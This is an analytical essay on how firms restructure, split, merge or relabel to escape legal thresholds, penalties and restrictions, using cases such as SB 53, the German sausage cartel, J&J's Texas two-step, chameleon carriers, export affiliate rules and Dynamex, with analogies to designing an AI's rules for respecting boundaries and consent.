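A genuine break-up would also be expensive. Each new owner would want a profit and could renegotiate or leave when the contracts ended. Writing a safety framework would almost certainly be cheaper for a firm of this size. Japanese groups split for $15,000 a year because separating a transport division cost them little. A developer approaching $500 million in revenue would more likely avoid SB 53 by letting an independent reseller take on some of its customers, so that part of the revenue never reaches the developer's accounts.

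### Dividing up the training

A developer could also try to stay below SB 53's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations by splitting training into stages. SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or material modification, as Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* describes. Without that clause, a developer could train a base model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, add another 0.2 × 10²⁶ as "fine-tuning", and remain below the threshold at each stage. The clause brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes the result a frontier model.

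Suppose instead that the three companies train one model in sequence, each performing a third of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations it takes. If the founders control all three, the finished model exceeds the compute threshold and the group's revenue exceeds the revenue threshold, so dividing the work is unlikely to help.

If the companies have independent owners, the result depends on whose computation counts. If the total includes earlier companies' work on the same model, the last company takes it past 10²⁶ operations and becomes a frontier developer, but not a large one, because its revenue is only $400 million. The first company may not even know that its model later exceeded the threshold. If each developer counts only its own operations, none exceeds 0.4 × 10²⁶, and even the requirements for transparency reports and the whistleblower rules no longer apply. A limit on the computing power or money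 each AI agent could use would have the same gap if several agents could work on one task in turn.

### Regulating the developer or the model

Under SB 53, whether a developer counts as a frontier developer depends on the model, and whether it has the heaviest duties depends on the company. The EU's AI Act bases its test on the model. DLA Piper notes that the Act applies stricter requirements to general-purpose AI above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Revenue isn't part of that test, so selling the three companies to different owners wouldn't change the model's status. Dividing the training among them wouldn't help either, because even if each company counted only its own third, that would be 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the EU's threshold.

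The main argument for regulating the developer is that many dangers depend on how a company behaves. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and staff can give an unreleased model access to important systems. One framework can cover all of a company's models, including those still in training, and nobody has to decide whether a new version counts as a new model. A revenue threshold also spares small companies the paperwork.

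A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors and no customers could train a frontier model and still not count as a large developer. Revenue is also easier to move between companies than the ability to train a model. Nearly anyone who can pay for 10²⁶ operations can afford to write a safety framework, so the revenue test seems to protect few businesses that need it. It also gives the others a reason to restructure.

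Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold on a model's training computation gradually exempts more of the models it was meant to cover. A developer could also train several specialised models, each below the threshold, and combine them in one product. The regulator would then have to decide what counts as one model, which may be no easier than deciding what counts as one company.

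A law meant to prevent catastrophes should probably drop the revenue test and apply its heaviest duties to every developer of a frontier model. SB 53's affiliate clause would then matter much less, and regulators could concentrate on adding up computation across companies. Public reports should help with that, because customers and rivals may notice that three supposedly separate companies are describing the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California's transparency reports are public, while comparable EU disclosures go directly to regulators.

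Whatever the test, someone has to keep it up to date. Japan amended its threshold two and a half years after the tax began, after the wave of splitting had peaked. The United States took 21 years to adopt attribution for farm payments after USDA proposed it. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions and recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

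## Moving assets or activity away from a penalty or restriction

The farm families and the Japanese trucking group S-Line restructured to get better treatment under a rule in future. A company can also restructure to escape a penalty it already faces. Suppose a court orders the distributor to give the bakers' co-op 100 sacks as compensation for grain that the distributor's AI took without consent. The distributor's owners can move its stores, lorries, staff and customers into a second company, then either dissolve the first or leave it with the debt and no assets to cover it.

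When owners can escape a penalty by moving the business, they never lose more than the cost of the move. If moving costs the equivalent of five sacks, they lose at most five, whether the court orders them to pay 100 sacks or 10,000. Raising the penalty only gives them a stronger reason to move.

Owners can get around a restriction in the same way. If the AI has instructions not to sell flour to a particular bakery, the bakery's owners can found a second bakery and order through it.

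### The German sausage cartel

From 2003, a group of German meat companies told each other about planned price increases and agreed to raise sausage prices together. Officials raided them in July 2009, according to *Fines and files*, an article by the legal publisher Lexxion. On 15 July 2014 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, fined 21 manufacturers and 33 individuals a total of about €338 million.

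Each corporate fine applied to one particular company, and several of those companies belonged to larger groups. Over the following months, as the law firm McDermott explains in *Game Over for the „Sausage Gap“*, some groups dissolved the fined company and transferred its assets to a sister company or another part of the group. German law at the time gave the authority no way to collect the money from whoever now had the assets. The Bundeskartellamt's *Sausage gap* (2017) lists the fines that lapsed:

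| Company | Fine | Authority's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Böklunder Plumrose and Könecke (both in the Zur Mühlen group) | €128 million | October 2016 |
| Bell Deutschland Holding | €99.6 million | June 2017 |
| Sickendiek | €6.9 million | June 2017 |
| Marten | €3.2 million | June 2017 |

These add up to about €238 million, so five of the 21 companies avoided 70% of the total amount fined. By June 2017, eleven other companies and 15 individuals had final fines totalling about €71 million, and the remaining five companies were still contesting about €25 million. Most of the companies that escaped had received the largest fines, so they had the most to gain. But Marten restructured when it faced a fine of only €3.2 million, so restructuring was probably quite cheap, unless Marten had other reasons for it.

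### Making successors and parents pay

In 2017 Germany amended its competition law to introduce successor liability, so whoever takes over a company's business also takes over its penalties. The amendment also made controlling parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' fines. It applied only to new cases, so the €238 million stayed uncollected.

If the distributor moves its lorries and stores to a sister company, successor liability lets the co-op collect from the sister. If the distributor instead sells everything to strangers and hands the cash to its parent, the co-op needs a claim against the parent. Neither remedy helps much when the cash goes to thousands of small shareholders, because none of them controls the distributor or has taken over its business.

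Successor liability can also hurt honest buyers. Someone who pays full price for the distributor's lorries hasn't helped it escape a penalty, since the distributor now has the cash. But a buyer who might inherit an unknown penalty will offer less or stay away. A sensible rule would therefore treat a sale at a fair price differently from a transfer within a group.

A penalty can fail even without a restructuring if officials choose the wrong company. A court reduced the meat producer Heidemann's fine to zero, partly because the evidence was too weak and partly because the Bundeskartellamt had fined the wrong company in the Heidemann group, Lexxion reports. Holding the whole group liable makes that mistake less damaging.

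An AI's rule could avoid some of these problems by attaching the duty to the property. If whoever has the co-op's grain must return it, moving the grain to a new company doesn't remove the duty. This works only while the AI can identify the grain, so it fails once someone has mixed the grain with other grain or sold it. It also doesn't work for fines.

### The Texas two-step

While the sausage companies moved their assets away from a penalty, a company using the *Texas two-step* moves its liabilities away from its assets. It first divides itself through a divisional merger, which Texas law allows, putting the business in one resulting company and the injury claims in another. The company with the claims then files for bankruptcy and asks the court to resolve all present and future claims in one process, as Litigation Conferences explains in *J&J Advances $6.5B Texas Two‑Step Talc Settlement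 Plan*. The rest of the group never enters bankruptcy.

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) tried this with its talcum powder. Starting around 2013, thousands of users sued, alleging that the powder contained asbestos and had given them cancer. J&J maintains that its talc is safe and asbestos-free. In 2021 it used a divisional merger to create a subsidiary, LTL Management, which took on the claims and filed for bankruptcy.

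A federal appeals court ordered that case dismissed in January 2023 because LTL wasn't in financial distress. Under a funding agreement, LTL could call on J&J and its consumer business for about $61.5 billion to pay talc claims. LTL filed again within hours of the dismissal taking effect that April, and a New Jersey bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case in July on similar grounds. J&J had to fund LTL to keep the division from looking like an attempt to cheat the claimants, but the funding it promised left LTL with too much money to need bankruptcy.

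In September 2024 J&J tried a third time in a Texas court, through a subsidiary called Red River Talc. It offered about $9 billion to settle roughly 90,000 claims. In return, it wanted the court to free J&J and hundreds of related businesses, including shops that had sold the powder, from further claims. Lowenstein Sandler's *J&J Bankruptcy Filing Dismissed* explains that at least 75% of affected claimants had to accept the plan and that only 70% did at first.

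The judge rejected the Red River bankruptcy plan on 31 March 2025. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's Red River Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* attributes the decision to voting irregularities and to the plan's release of claims against businesses that weren't bankrupt themselves. The Supreme Court had restricted such releases in 2024, in a case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma. Cadwalader expects the restriction to make it much harder for a parent company to settle injury claims against itself by putting a subsidiary through bankruptcy.

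These decisions left it legal for a company to divide itself in Texas to separate the claims against it from its business. The courts objected to what J&J wanted from bankruptcy after the division. Creditors can still challenge a division that leaves too little money to pay them.

J&J didn't appeal. It returned to contesting the claims in ordinary courts and took back about $7 billion it had set aside for the bankruptcy plan. Johnson & Johnson (2025) reported that it had won 16 of the 17 ovarian cancer cases tried in the previous 11 years. In July 2026, claimants in two test cases withdrew the experts who were to testify that talc had caused particular women's cancer. The federal judge in charge of the combined lawsuits then ordered claimants to show why he shouldn't dismiss the rest.

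Five days later, J&J announced a proposed $5.5 billion settlement of the roughly 76,000 remaining ovarian claims. It would pay at most $3 billion in 2027 and the rest in 2028 or later. According to Johnson & Johnson (2026), the deal depends on at least 95% of the remaining claims participating.

The Red River plan offered an average of about $100,000 per claim, while the 2026 proposal offers about $72,000. Claimants who defeated the restructuring may therefore end up with less than it would have paid them. Problems with their evidence probably explain more of the drop than the bankruptcy ruling does, and the averages don't account for when the money arrives.

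There is a decent argument for a single process, which can treat similar claimants alike, keep money aside for people who fall ill later and avoid decades of separate trials. The objection is that J&J wanted bankruptcy's protections without exposing its own business to the risks. J&J's manoeuvre was milder than the sausage companies' because it came with billions of dollars for the claimants. It would mainly have changed which court and procedure decided the claims.

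J&J also separated its consumer health business, which became an independent company called Kenvue in 2023. J&J kept the liabilities and agreed to cover any costs Kenvue might face from talc lawsuits in the United States and Canada. This also separates a business from its liabilities, but it does claimants little harm because J&J can pay. An AI that looks for shedding should check whether the entity left with a duty can still carry it out.

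### Trucking companies with new names

Some American trucking companies with a history of safety violations escape their record by registering under a new name and number. They may keep the same trucks and drivers. Regulators call these companies chameleon carriers.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) couldn't count them, because tens of thousands of carriers register every year and it would have had to investigate each one. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) used a cheaper method with two conditions:

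1. *Match*: the new applicant's registration details match those of an earlier carrier.
2. *Motive*: the earlier carrier had a reason to disappear, such as a history of safety violations.

The number of new applicants that met both conditions rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. GAO found that 18% of these suspected chameleons were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Crashes involving the suspected chameleons killed 217 people and injured 3,561 between 2005 and 2010, according to GAO figures in Truckinginfo's *FMCSA Urged to Step Up Effort Against Reincarnated Carriers*.

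These figures don't show that re-registration caused the crashes, and some of the suspects were probably legitimate businesses. The motive condition also selects carriers linked to poor safety records, so we would expect them to have a higher crash rate if past violations predict crashes. But that predictive link would be a good reason to worry about re-registration, because a new number hides a record that would have helped officials decide which companies to inspect.

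In 2010 FMCSA was vetting only bus companies and household movers, which made up 2% of new applicants. It began testing GAO's method in June 2013 and extended its vetting to all new carriers, including freight companies, in February 2016. In its early analysis, FMCSA found the method generally successful at identifying risky applicants.

After identifying a suspect, FMCSA still had to prove that two carriers were really one. A 2010 decision had left it unclear whether a state or a federal legal standard applied, so investigators gathered evidence for both. Proving a case took a lot of work, the maximum fines were low, and FMCSA couldn't stop a carrier from obtaining several registration numbers.

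The low fines matter because of a simple calculation. Suppose a company faces a penalty F and can move its business at a cost c. With probability q, officials connect the new company to the old one, and the owners then pay F plus an extra penalty s for the evasion. Moving the business pays when

c + q(F + s) < F

For the distributor, let F be 100 sacks and c be five. If officials connect half of such companies and there is no extra penalty, the distributor loses 55 sacks on average by moving, instead of 100 by staying. The extra penalty would have to be at least 90 sacks to remove the incentive to move. If officials connect nine companies in ten, about six sacks are enough. So where the law caps the extra penalty at a low level, officials have to catch nearly everyone to remove the incentive.

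Carriers can also learn to avoid a match by registering with a new telephone number or a relative's name. The old carrier's record is harder to change, but if nothing matches, officials don't know which old record to check. An AI that used the same method would do better to compare things that are hard to replace, such as premises, vehicles and major customers. It should also treat a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof, because someone who innocently buys a failed firm's lorries and takes over its depot will also match that firm.

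### Export restrictions and the 49% subsidiary

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other organisations. Exporters need a licence to supply them with certain goods. The law firm Fenwick notes in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* that these restrictions historically didn't extend to a listed company's subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

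In September 2025, BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which applied the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule counts both direct and indirect holdings and adds together those of different listed parties. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it through 10 January 2027.

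In December 2026, the 50% rule is suspended, so a subsidiary is restricted only if it is itself listed or uses a listed address. The following table compares what applies during the suspension with what the rule would require. It assumes that the subsidiary isn't listed and no other restriction applies.

| Who owns the subsidiary | During the suspension | With the rule in effect |
|---|---|---|
| One listed company owns 100% | No licence needed | Licence needed |
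| One listed company owns 50% | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| One listed company owns 49%, another owns 1% | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| One listed company owns 49%, unlisted investors own the rest | No licence needed | No licence needed under the 50% test |

The Affiliates Rule avoids the mistake in the old farm-payment rule, which let families use corporations that they owned in exactly equal halves. But a listed company can still get below the limit by selling 51% of a subsidiary to unlisted investors. It may keep control with the remaining 49% if the other owners are friendly or too scattered to act together, though they might stop co-operating. Even at 49%, the restriction still applies if an exporter knows that the subsidiary will pass the goods to its listed owner, because the listed owner is then the real customer. Fenwick adds that the Affiliates Rule introduced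 new checks for exporters dealing with affiliates of listed companies.

The suspension has given listed companies 14 months to rearrange their holdings. Unless BIS extends it again, the licence requirements will return automatically, according to Paul, Weiss's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*. Companies that have reduced their stakes to 49% by then will be outside the test when it returns.

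A newer rule deals with activity instead of goods. A Chinese company that can't import advanced AI chips might use them remotely, in a data centre in another country. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

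This rule doesn't depend on a list of names, so a company whose ultimate parent is Chinese can't escape it by founding a new subsidiary in Singapore. Whether the rule covers a company in which a Chinese firm holds 49% depends on how officials identify the ultimate parent. A customer might also avoid the rule by dividing its work among several data centres so that none provides a "significant" amount, unless officials add the amounts together.

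An AI ordered not to supply a particular customer faces the same choice. If it checks only the customer's name, the customer can get around the order by forming a new company. If it also checks who owns the new company, the owners can sell just enough shares to pass. Asking where the goods will end up is closer to the purpose of the order, but the AI then has to rely on answers that the buyer has a reason to falsify.

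### Laws that tell courts to ignore corporate form

Legislators can also write a general clause against restructuring to avoid liability, as California's did in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill would have required developers of very large AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it that September.

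Under the clause, a court "shall disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as other law allowed, if it reached two conclusions:

- The companies, in developing their corporate structure, "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or the enforcement of a court order.

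Joint liability means the state could collect the whole amount from any of the companies. The clause would probably have covered an AI developer that copied the sausage companies by moving its business to a sister company after a penalty. It wouldn't have covered a sale to independent owners, because they aren't affiliates. SB 1047 also invalidated contracts that tried to shift a developer's liability onto its customers, and it counted a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person. That definition might have helped against several companies that train one model together.

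The purpose would have been the hardest part to prove. Groups create subsidiaries for tax, insurance and management reasons, and a competent lawyer would make sure the records mention those. A rule for an AI could drop the purpose condition and apply whenever the structure stops an injured party from recovering what it is owed. That would sometimes make an innocent group pay for harm done by one of its companies, which seems more acceptable than leaving the victim with nothing. However, companies also use separate subsidiaries to limit the losses from risky but useful projects, and some of those projects wouldn't go ahead under such a rule.

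New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act seems to have had a similar clause. The legislature passed the Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes for the legislature to make later. Palfreyman (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*, wrote that the Act let regulators disregard a company's separate legal status if it had structured itself in bad faith, and that the Act invalidated contracts shifting liability to others. His article gives the lower penalties from the agreed changes but defines a developer as the June version did, so the clause he describes most likely comes from the June version.

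Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They changed the law considerably:

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers whose revenue, with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
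| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not among the violations that carry these penalties |

It is unclear whether the clause on corporate structure survived. It doesn't appear in the paragraph that sets the new penalties in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, or in two summaries of the amended law, PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). These omissions are only weak evidence that the legislature removed it, because short summaries often leave out instructions to courts. Even without the clause, general law lets courts ignore a company's separate status in serious cases such as fraud.

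The clause would matter less now, because a developer with more than $500 million in revenue has little reason to reorganise itself to avoid a $3 million penalty. Under SB 1047, the state could have sought damages for harm on the scale of mass casualties, which would have given a developer a strong reason to leave the liability with a company that had no assets. The amended RAISE Act, like SB 53, adds up affiliates' revenues, but the total determines which developers have duties, not which companies must pay.

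The original RAISE bill also attached duties to the model itself. Under the New York State Senate's text, anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model became the responsible developer if the seller kept none of those rights. A developer therefore couldn't escape the duties by selling its model to a sister company, because the sister would take them on. But if the developer kept one minor right and transferred the rest, it would remain the responsible developer, and its owners could then empty it of money and staff. A safer version would make both companies responsible until the seller had given up every right.

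The amended law gives officials a new way to notice restructuring, because large developers will have to file a list of their owners before they can develop or operate a frontier model in New York. They will have to renew the list every two years and update it when ownership changes. Private companies must name anyone who owns at least 5%, according to PRIA's summary. Officials could compare these lists, as FMCSA compares trucking registrations, and notice when a developer's owners also appear on a new company's list. But only large developers have to file, so a new company with the same owners may not appear in the records until it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $500 million.

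## Merging and nesting to turn a boundary crossing into an internal matter

The distributor that owes the bakers' co-op 100 sacks of grain can buy the co-op, which is simpler than moving its assets out of reach. It then owes the grain to itself, and its AI can move the co-op's grain without outside consent. Someone can get a similar result by putting an exposed asset inside a protected entity, or by redrawing an entity's boundary to exclude a person who used to be inside it.

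### When two companies count as one

US antitrust law gives companies a strong reason to count as a single firm. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement needs at least two parties. Section 2 covers a firm acting alone, but only if it monopolises a market or threatens to. Two branches of one bakery can therefore agree on the price of bread, which would be illegal for two rival bakeries.

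The US Supreme Court, in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), considered whether a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as two parties. Copperweld had bought Regal, another company's steel-tubing division, and turned it into a subsidiary. When a former Regal manager founded a competitor, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the firm that had agreed to supply him with a tubing mill. The supplier backed out two days later, and the competitor started production nine months late. A jury cleared the supplier but found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other, and awarded about $2.5 million, which was tripled under antitrust law.

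The Court reversed this by five votes to three. It reasoned that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have "a complete unity of interest" and that the parent can take full control at any time. Regal had operated in much the same way when it was a division, and nobody could have accused it of conspiring with its owner then. A rule based on legal form was also easy to escape. After the Court held in 1951 that two Seagram subsidiaries were liable for conspiring, Seagram converted its subsidiaries into divisions.

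In an earlier case, the Court had suggested that companies which enjoy the advantages of separate incorporation must accept the duties of separate entities. The *Copperweld* majority rejected this because firms create subsidiaries for tax and management reasons unrelated to competition. It admitted that its approach left a gap, since one large firm can restrain trade just as much as two smaller ones acting together, but said that the law still applies to the original acquisition and that the rules on monopolies apply afterwards.

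Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had passed the Act to deal with trusts, which were groups of affiliated companies. The ruling therefore exempted the arrangements most like the Act's original target. He also argued that market power matters economically, not the number of actors, and that Copperweld and Regal had used their market power to keep out a third party. The majority was probably right that there was only one firm, but Stevens had a good point that this didn't make its conduct harmless.

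### Football teams with a joint company

The US Supreme Court returned to the question in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), with Stevens writing the opinion. The league's 32 teams have separate owners and trademarks, but since 1963 they had licensed those trademarks through a joint company, NFL Properties. In 2000 the teams authorised NFL Properties to grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok the sole right to make caps for all 32 teams for ten years. American Needle, which lost its licence, sued. The teams replied that they were a single entity when they licensed trademarks, and two lower courts agreed.

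The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It asked whether the agreement joined "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests", depriving the market of independent centres of decision-making. This test is functional, so neither separate registration nor a shared company settles it. Each team still owned its trademarks, could try to withdraw from the arrangement, and voted on NFL Properties' decisions with its own profits in mind. The Court found NFL Properties' own status a closer question, because it had its own management and the teams shared most of its revenue equally. But if sharing profits were enough, any cartel could escape the law by appointing a joint company as its exclusive seller.

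The teams also argued that they have to cooperate, because no team can play football alone. The Court answered that a nut and a bolt also work only together, but an agreement between their makers is still an agreement. The need to cooperate might justify what the teams did, but it didn't make them one firm. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether the licence was unreasonable.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. Schulman (2011) thinks it rules out the single-entity defence for virtually any joint venture. The law firm Pillsbury thinks some decisions by joint ventures may still count as the act of one firm, though it is unclear which. The government had proposed treating companies as one where they have "effectively merged" part of their operations, but the Court declined to rule on that test. In Robins Kaplan's *Antitrust lawyers react to NFL's high court loss*,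 Barry Brett complained that the Court had done nothing to clarify the law of joint ventures. *Copperweld* had also left open what happens when a parent owns only part of a subsidiary.

The test requires guessing what the parties would do if they were separate. The teams had sold their trademarks together for decades, but the Court treated this as weak evidence of unity, because the agreement itself may have been why they did not compete. The test also gives parties a reason to merge more completely. If the teams had sold their trademarks to NFL Properties in exchange for shares, it would have been harder to call them separate suppliers, but each team would have given up the power to license its own name.

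A group may also count as several entities under one rule and a single entity under another. *American Needle* describes a 1975 case about an Atlanta bank that held as much stock in several suburban banks as the law allowed, while friendly investors held much of the rest. The banks were separate enough to satisfy the ownership limit, but antitrust law didn't force them to compete, because nobody had set them up as competitors. The co-op might similarly claim three vetoes as three companies, then ask to be treated as one when that suits it. Counting the group the same way under every rule would stop this, but the rules test for different things, so different counts can both be correct.

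The functional test works well for a joint company. Suppose the distributor and the co-op set up a firm to run both their grain stores, and the distributor's AI gets that firm's consent to empty the co-op's store. The co-op still owns its grain and profits from its own bread, so there are two decision-makers and the AI still needs the co-op's consent.

A full merger is harder. *Copperweld* could treat internal dealings leniently because the acquisition was open to challenge, but a rule that only forbids taking grain has no such check. A designer would have to add one by treating the merger as a boundary crossing that needs the consent of the people who will lose their veto. Also, antitrust law mainly protects outsiders, such as customers and competitors, whereas the bakers at risk from the AI are inside the merged firm. A designer can therefore use courts' methods for counting decision-makers,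 but not their leniency towards whatever happens inside a firm.

### Hiding something in a hospital

In war, an army can try to protect its ammunition by storing it in a hospital. This would work every time if the law protected hospitals unconditionally, but if a hospital lost all protection as soon as anyone misused it, patients would die for what the soldiers had done.

Under *Article 19* of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949), a civilian hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit "acts harmful to the enemy", and only after the other side has given a warning that goes unheeded. Where appropriate, the warning must set a reasonable time limit. In *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (2025), Rao and Breitegger, legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), write that harmful acts under international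 humanitarian law (IHL) include using a hospital as an ammunition store, an observation post or a shelter for healthy soldiers. Treating wounded soldiers doesn't count, and neither does keeping the small arms that staff have taken from them. In case of doubt, according to the ICRC's *The protection of hospitals during armed conflicts*, an army must presume that nobody is misusing the hospital.

An army must give a warning before attacking a hospital that is being misused, even though this gives up surprise. With other civilian objects, it can skip the warning if military circumstances don't permit one. The warning gives the people misusing the hospital a chance to stop, patients a chance to leave, and the attacker a chance to discover that it was wrong. If the misuse stops, the army may not attack.

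Even an unheeded warning doesn't necessarily make the hospital a lawful target. Jourdan (2026) explains in *When loss of protection does not permit attack* that hospitals also have the general protection that covers all civilian objects. They lose that general protection only if they make an effective contribution to military action and attacking them would bring a definite military advantage at the time. His example is a remote medical outpost where an armed group has hidden obsolete communications equipment. The outpost may lose its special protection, but destroying it would achieve nothing, so the enemy may only take non-violent steps such as searching it. In its commentary, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a harmful act that wouldn't also make a hospital a military objective, so such cases may be rare.

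Even when an attack is lawful, it must target only the misused part of the hospital, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. Patients keep their own protection, as do staff who took no part in the misuse. An army that hides ammunition under a crowded ward may therefore still benefit, because an attack would kill too many people. The law accepts this to avoid abandoning the patients. But the army can no longer count on its ammunition being safe, and anything it keeps there can be searched and seized.

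Jourdan also distinguishes two ways to use a hospital as a shield without putting anything inside it. If an army parks a mobile clinic beside its artillery to deter an attack, it uses the clinic to commit a harmful act. If it moves the artillery next to an existing hospital, it breaks its duty to protect the hospital, but the hospital keeps its protection because nobody has done anything with the hospital itself. This distinction prevents a hospital from losing protection because of where someone else placed artillery, though it can seem artificial, since both arrangements deter an attack equally well. In both cases the artillery remains a lawful target, subject to the limits on harm to civilians.

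The distributor's AI could use a similar rule. Suppose a thief steals 100 sacks of grain from the distributor and stores them with the co-op, which refuses to let the AI collect them. Under the original rule, the stolen grain is safe for as long as the co-op refuses. Under a conditional rule, the AI would tell the co-op what it is looking for and allow three days to return the sacks or show that the AI is mistaken. If the co-op did neither, the AI could take those 100 sacks but none of the bakers' own grain.

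The thief could spend those three days moving the grain to another organisation, which would be entitled to its own warning. With ten willing hosts, he could gain a month. The AI could instead set a single deadline for the grain, so that each new host gets only the time remaining, but an honest host might then have too little time to reply.

Conditional protection also gives attackers a reason to make false accusations. Rao and Breitegger note that no treaty defines harmful acts, and that allegations of misuse are easy to make and hard to refute. Jourdan cites a count of 1,111 incidents that damaged or destroyed health facilities in 2024 despite these rules. An AI that is trying to get the co-op's grain and also decides whether the co-op is hiding something has the same conflict of interest. Someone independent should make that decision, and a distributor, unlike an army under fire, can usually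 wait for it.

What should happen after repeated misuse is also unsettled. Some argue that a hospital should eventually lose its protection for good. Rao and Breitegger wouldn't rule out the hospital regaining protection, though they accept that the enemy may need more reassurance than the return of doctors. Mull (2017), in *A Critique of the ICRC's Updated Commentary to the First Geneva Convention*, also rejects permanent loss. If the co-op keeps hiding stolen grain, more inspections would be a better response than ending its protection, since next year's bakers may not have been involved.

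### Workers who stop being employees

A company can also do the reverse of nesting and move a boundary so that someone falls outside it. Dynamex, a same-day delivery company, treated its drivers as employees until 2004, when it reclassified them all as independent contractors. According to the California Supreme Court, the drivers who sued said their work was similar to what the employees had done. The company wanted to save on labour costs, according to Quimbee's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County*. Drivers had to provide their own vehicles and pay their own taxes and insurance, but Dynamex still found the customers, set the delivery rates and dispatched the drivers.

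Employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage, overtime pay, breaks and workers' compensation insurance, while contractors aren't, according to a briefing by the California State Assembly. So a company that relabels its workers can stop providing these without breaking any rule about how to treat employees.

In 2018 the state's Supreme Court responded with a three-part test, the ABC test, which legislators later extended. Under section 2775 of the California Labor Code, a worker counts as an employee unless the hiring company proves all three of the following:

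- A: The worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in fact.
- B: The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *ABC Test* says that a shop that calls in a plumber satisfies part B, but a bakery that regularly hires decorators for its custom cakes doesn't. It also cites a Vermont case in which a clothing company failed part A because it gave its home knitters the patterns, even though they could choose when to knit. Part C requires that the worker's business already exist, and a contract that calls someone an independent contractor isn't enough.

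Relabelling a worker costs a company almost nothing, but passing this test requires giving up control and hiring people who really run their own businesses. The burden of proof also helps, because workers keep their protection when the facts are unclear. Part B is hard to satisfy with paperwork, though a delivery company might try describing its business as software that matches customers with drivers.

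Exemptions give companies another way to avoid the test. CalChamber, a business group, explains that the test doesn't apply to a "bona fide business-to-business contracting relationship", which can include a contract with one person's limited liability company. A company could therefore ask each driver to form one, and someone would have to check whether the new businesses were genuine. State Fund's *Conditional Exemptions* lists a separate exemption for app-based drivers who meet certain conditions. A strict test also has drawbacks, since some cake decorators may prefer to be contractors.

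The co-op's manager could use relabelling to help the distributor. Suppose he reclassifies 25 of the 40 bakers as outside suppliers. They still work the same shifts at the same ovens, but they lose their votes because only members can vote. Selling the grain store used to require 21 votes, and now it requires eight. If eight members vote for the sale, an AI that checks the membership list will conclude that the co-op has consented.

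An AI could borrow California's presumption and keep counting the 25 as members until the manager proves that their position has really changed. The presumption should apply only to people who have lost their membership, because someone who works at the co-op but never joined has no vote to protect.

### Who can consent for the people inside

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An AI that protected boundaries without recognising consent would stop the operation. He hoped that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", procedures that would make it safe for agents to cooperate, could solve this problem, but he didn't see how to work out the mathematics.

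Surgery is a fairly easy case, because the person who consents is also the person who bears the wound and hopes to benefit. In a company, these can be different people. Suppose the distributor buys the co-op, keeps the bakers as employees, and consents on the co-op's behalf to everything its AI proposes. Whether that consent is enough should depend on what the AI wants to do:

| Proposed action | Whose consent the AI should need |
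|---|---|
| Move the co-op's grain to another store | The parent company's |
| Take a van that one baker owns and parks in the yard | That baker's |
| Read the bakers' private messages | Each baker's |
| Run the ovens in a way that could burn the staff | Each baker's, if safety law allows it at all |

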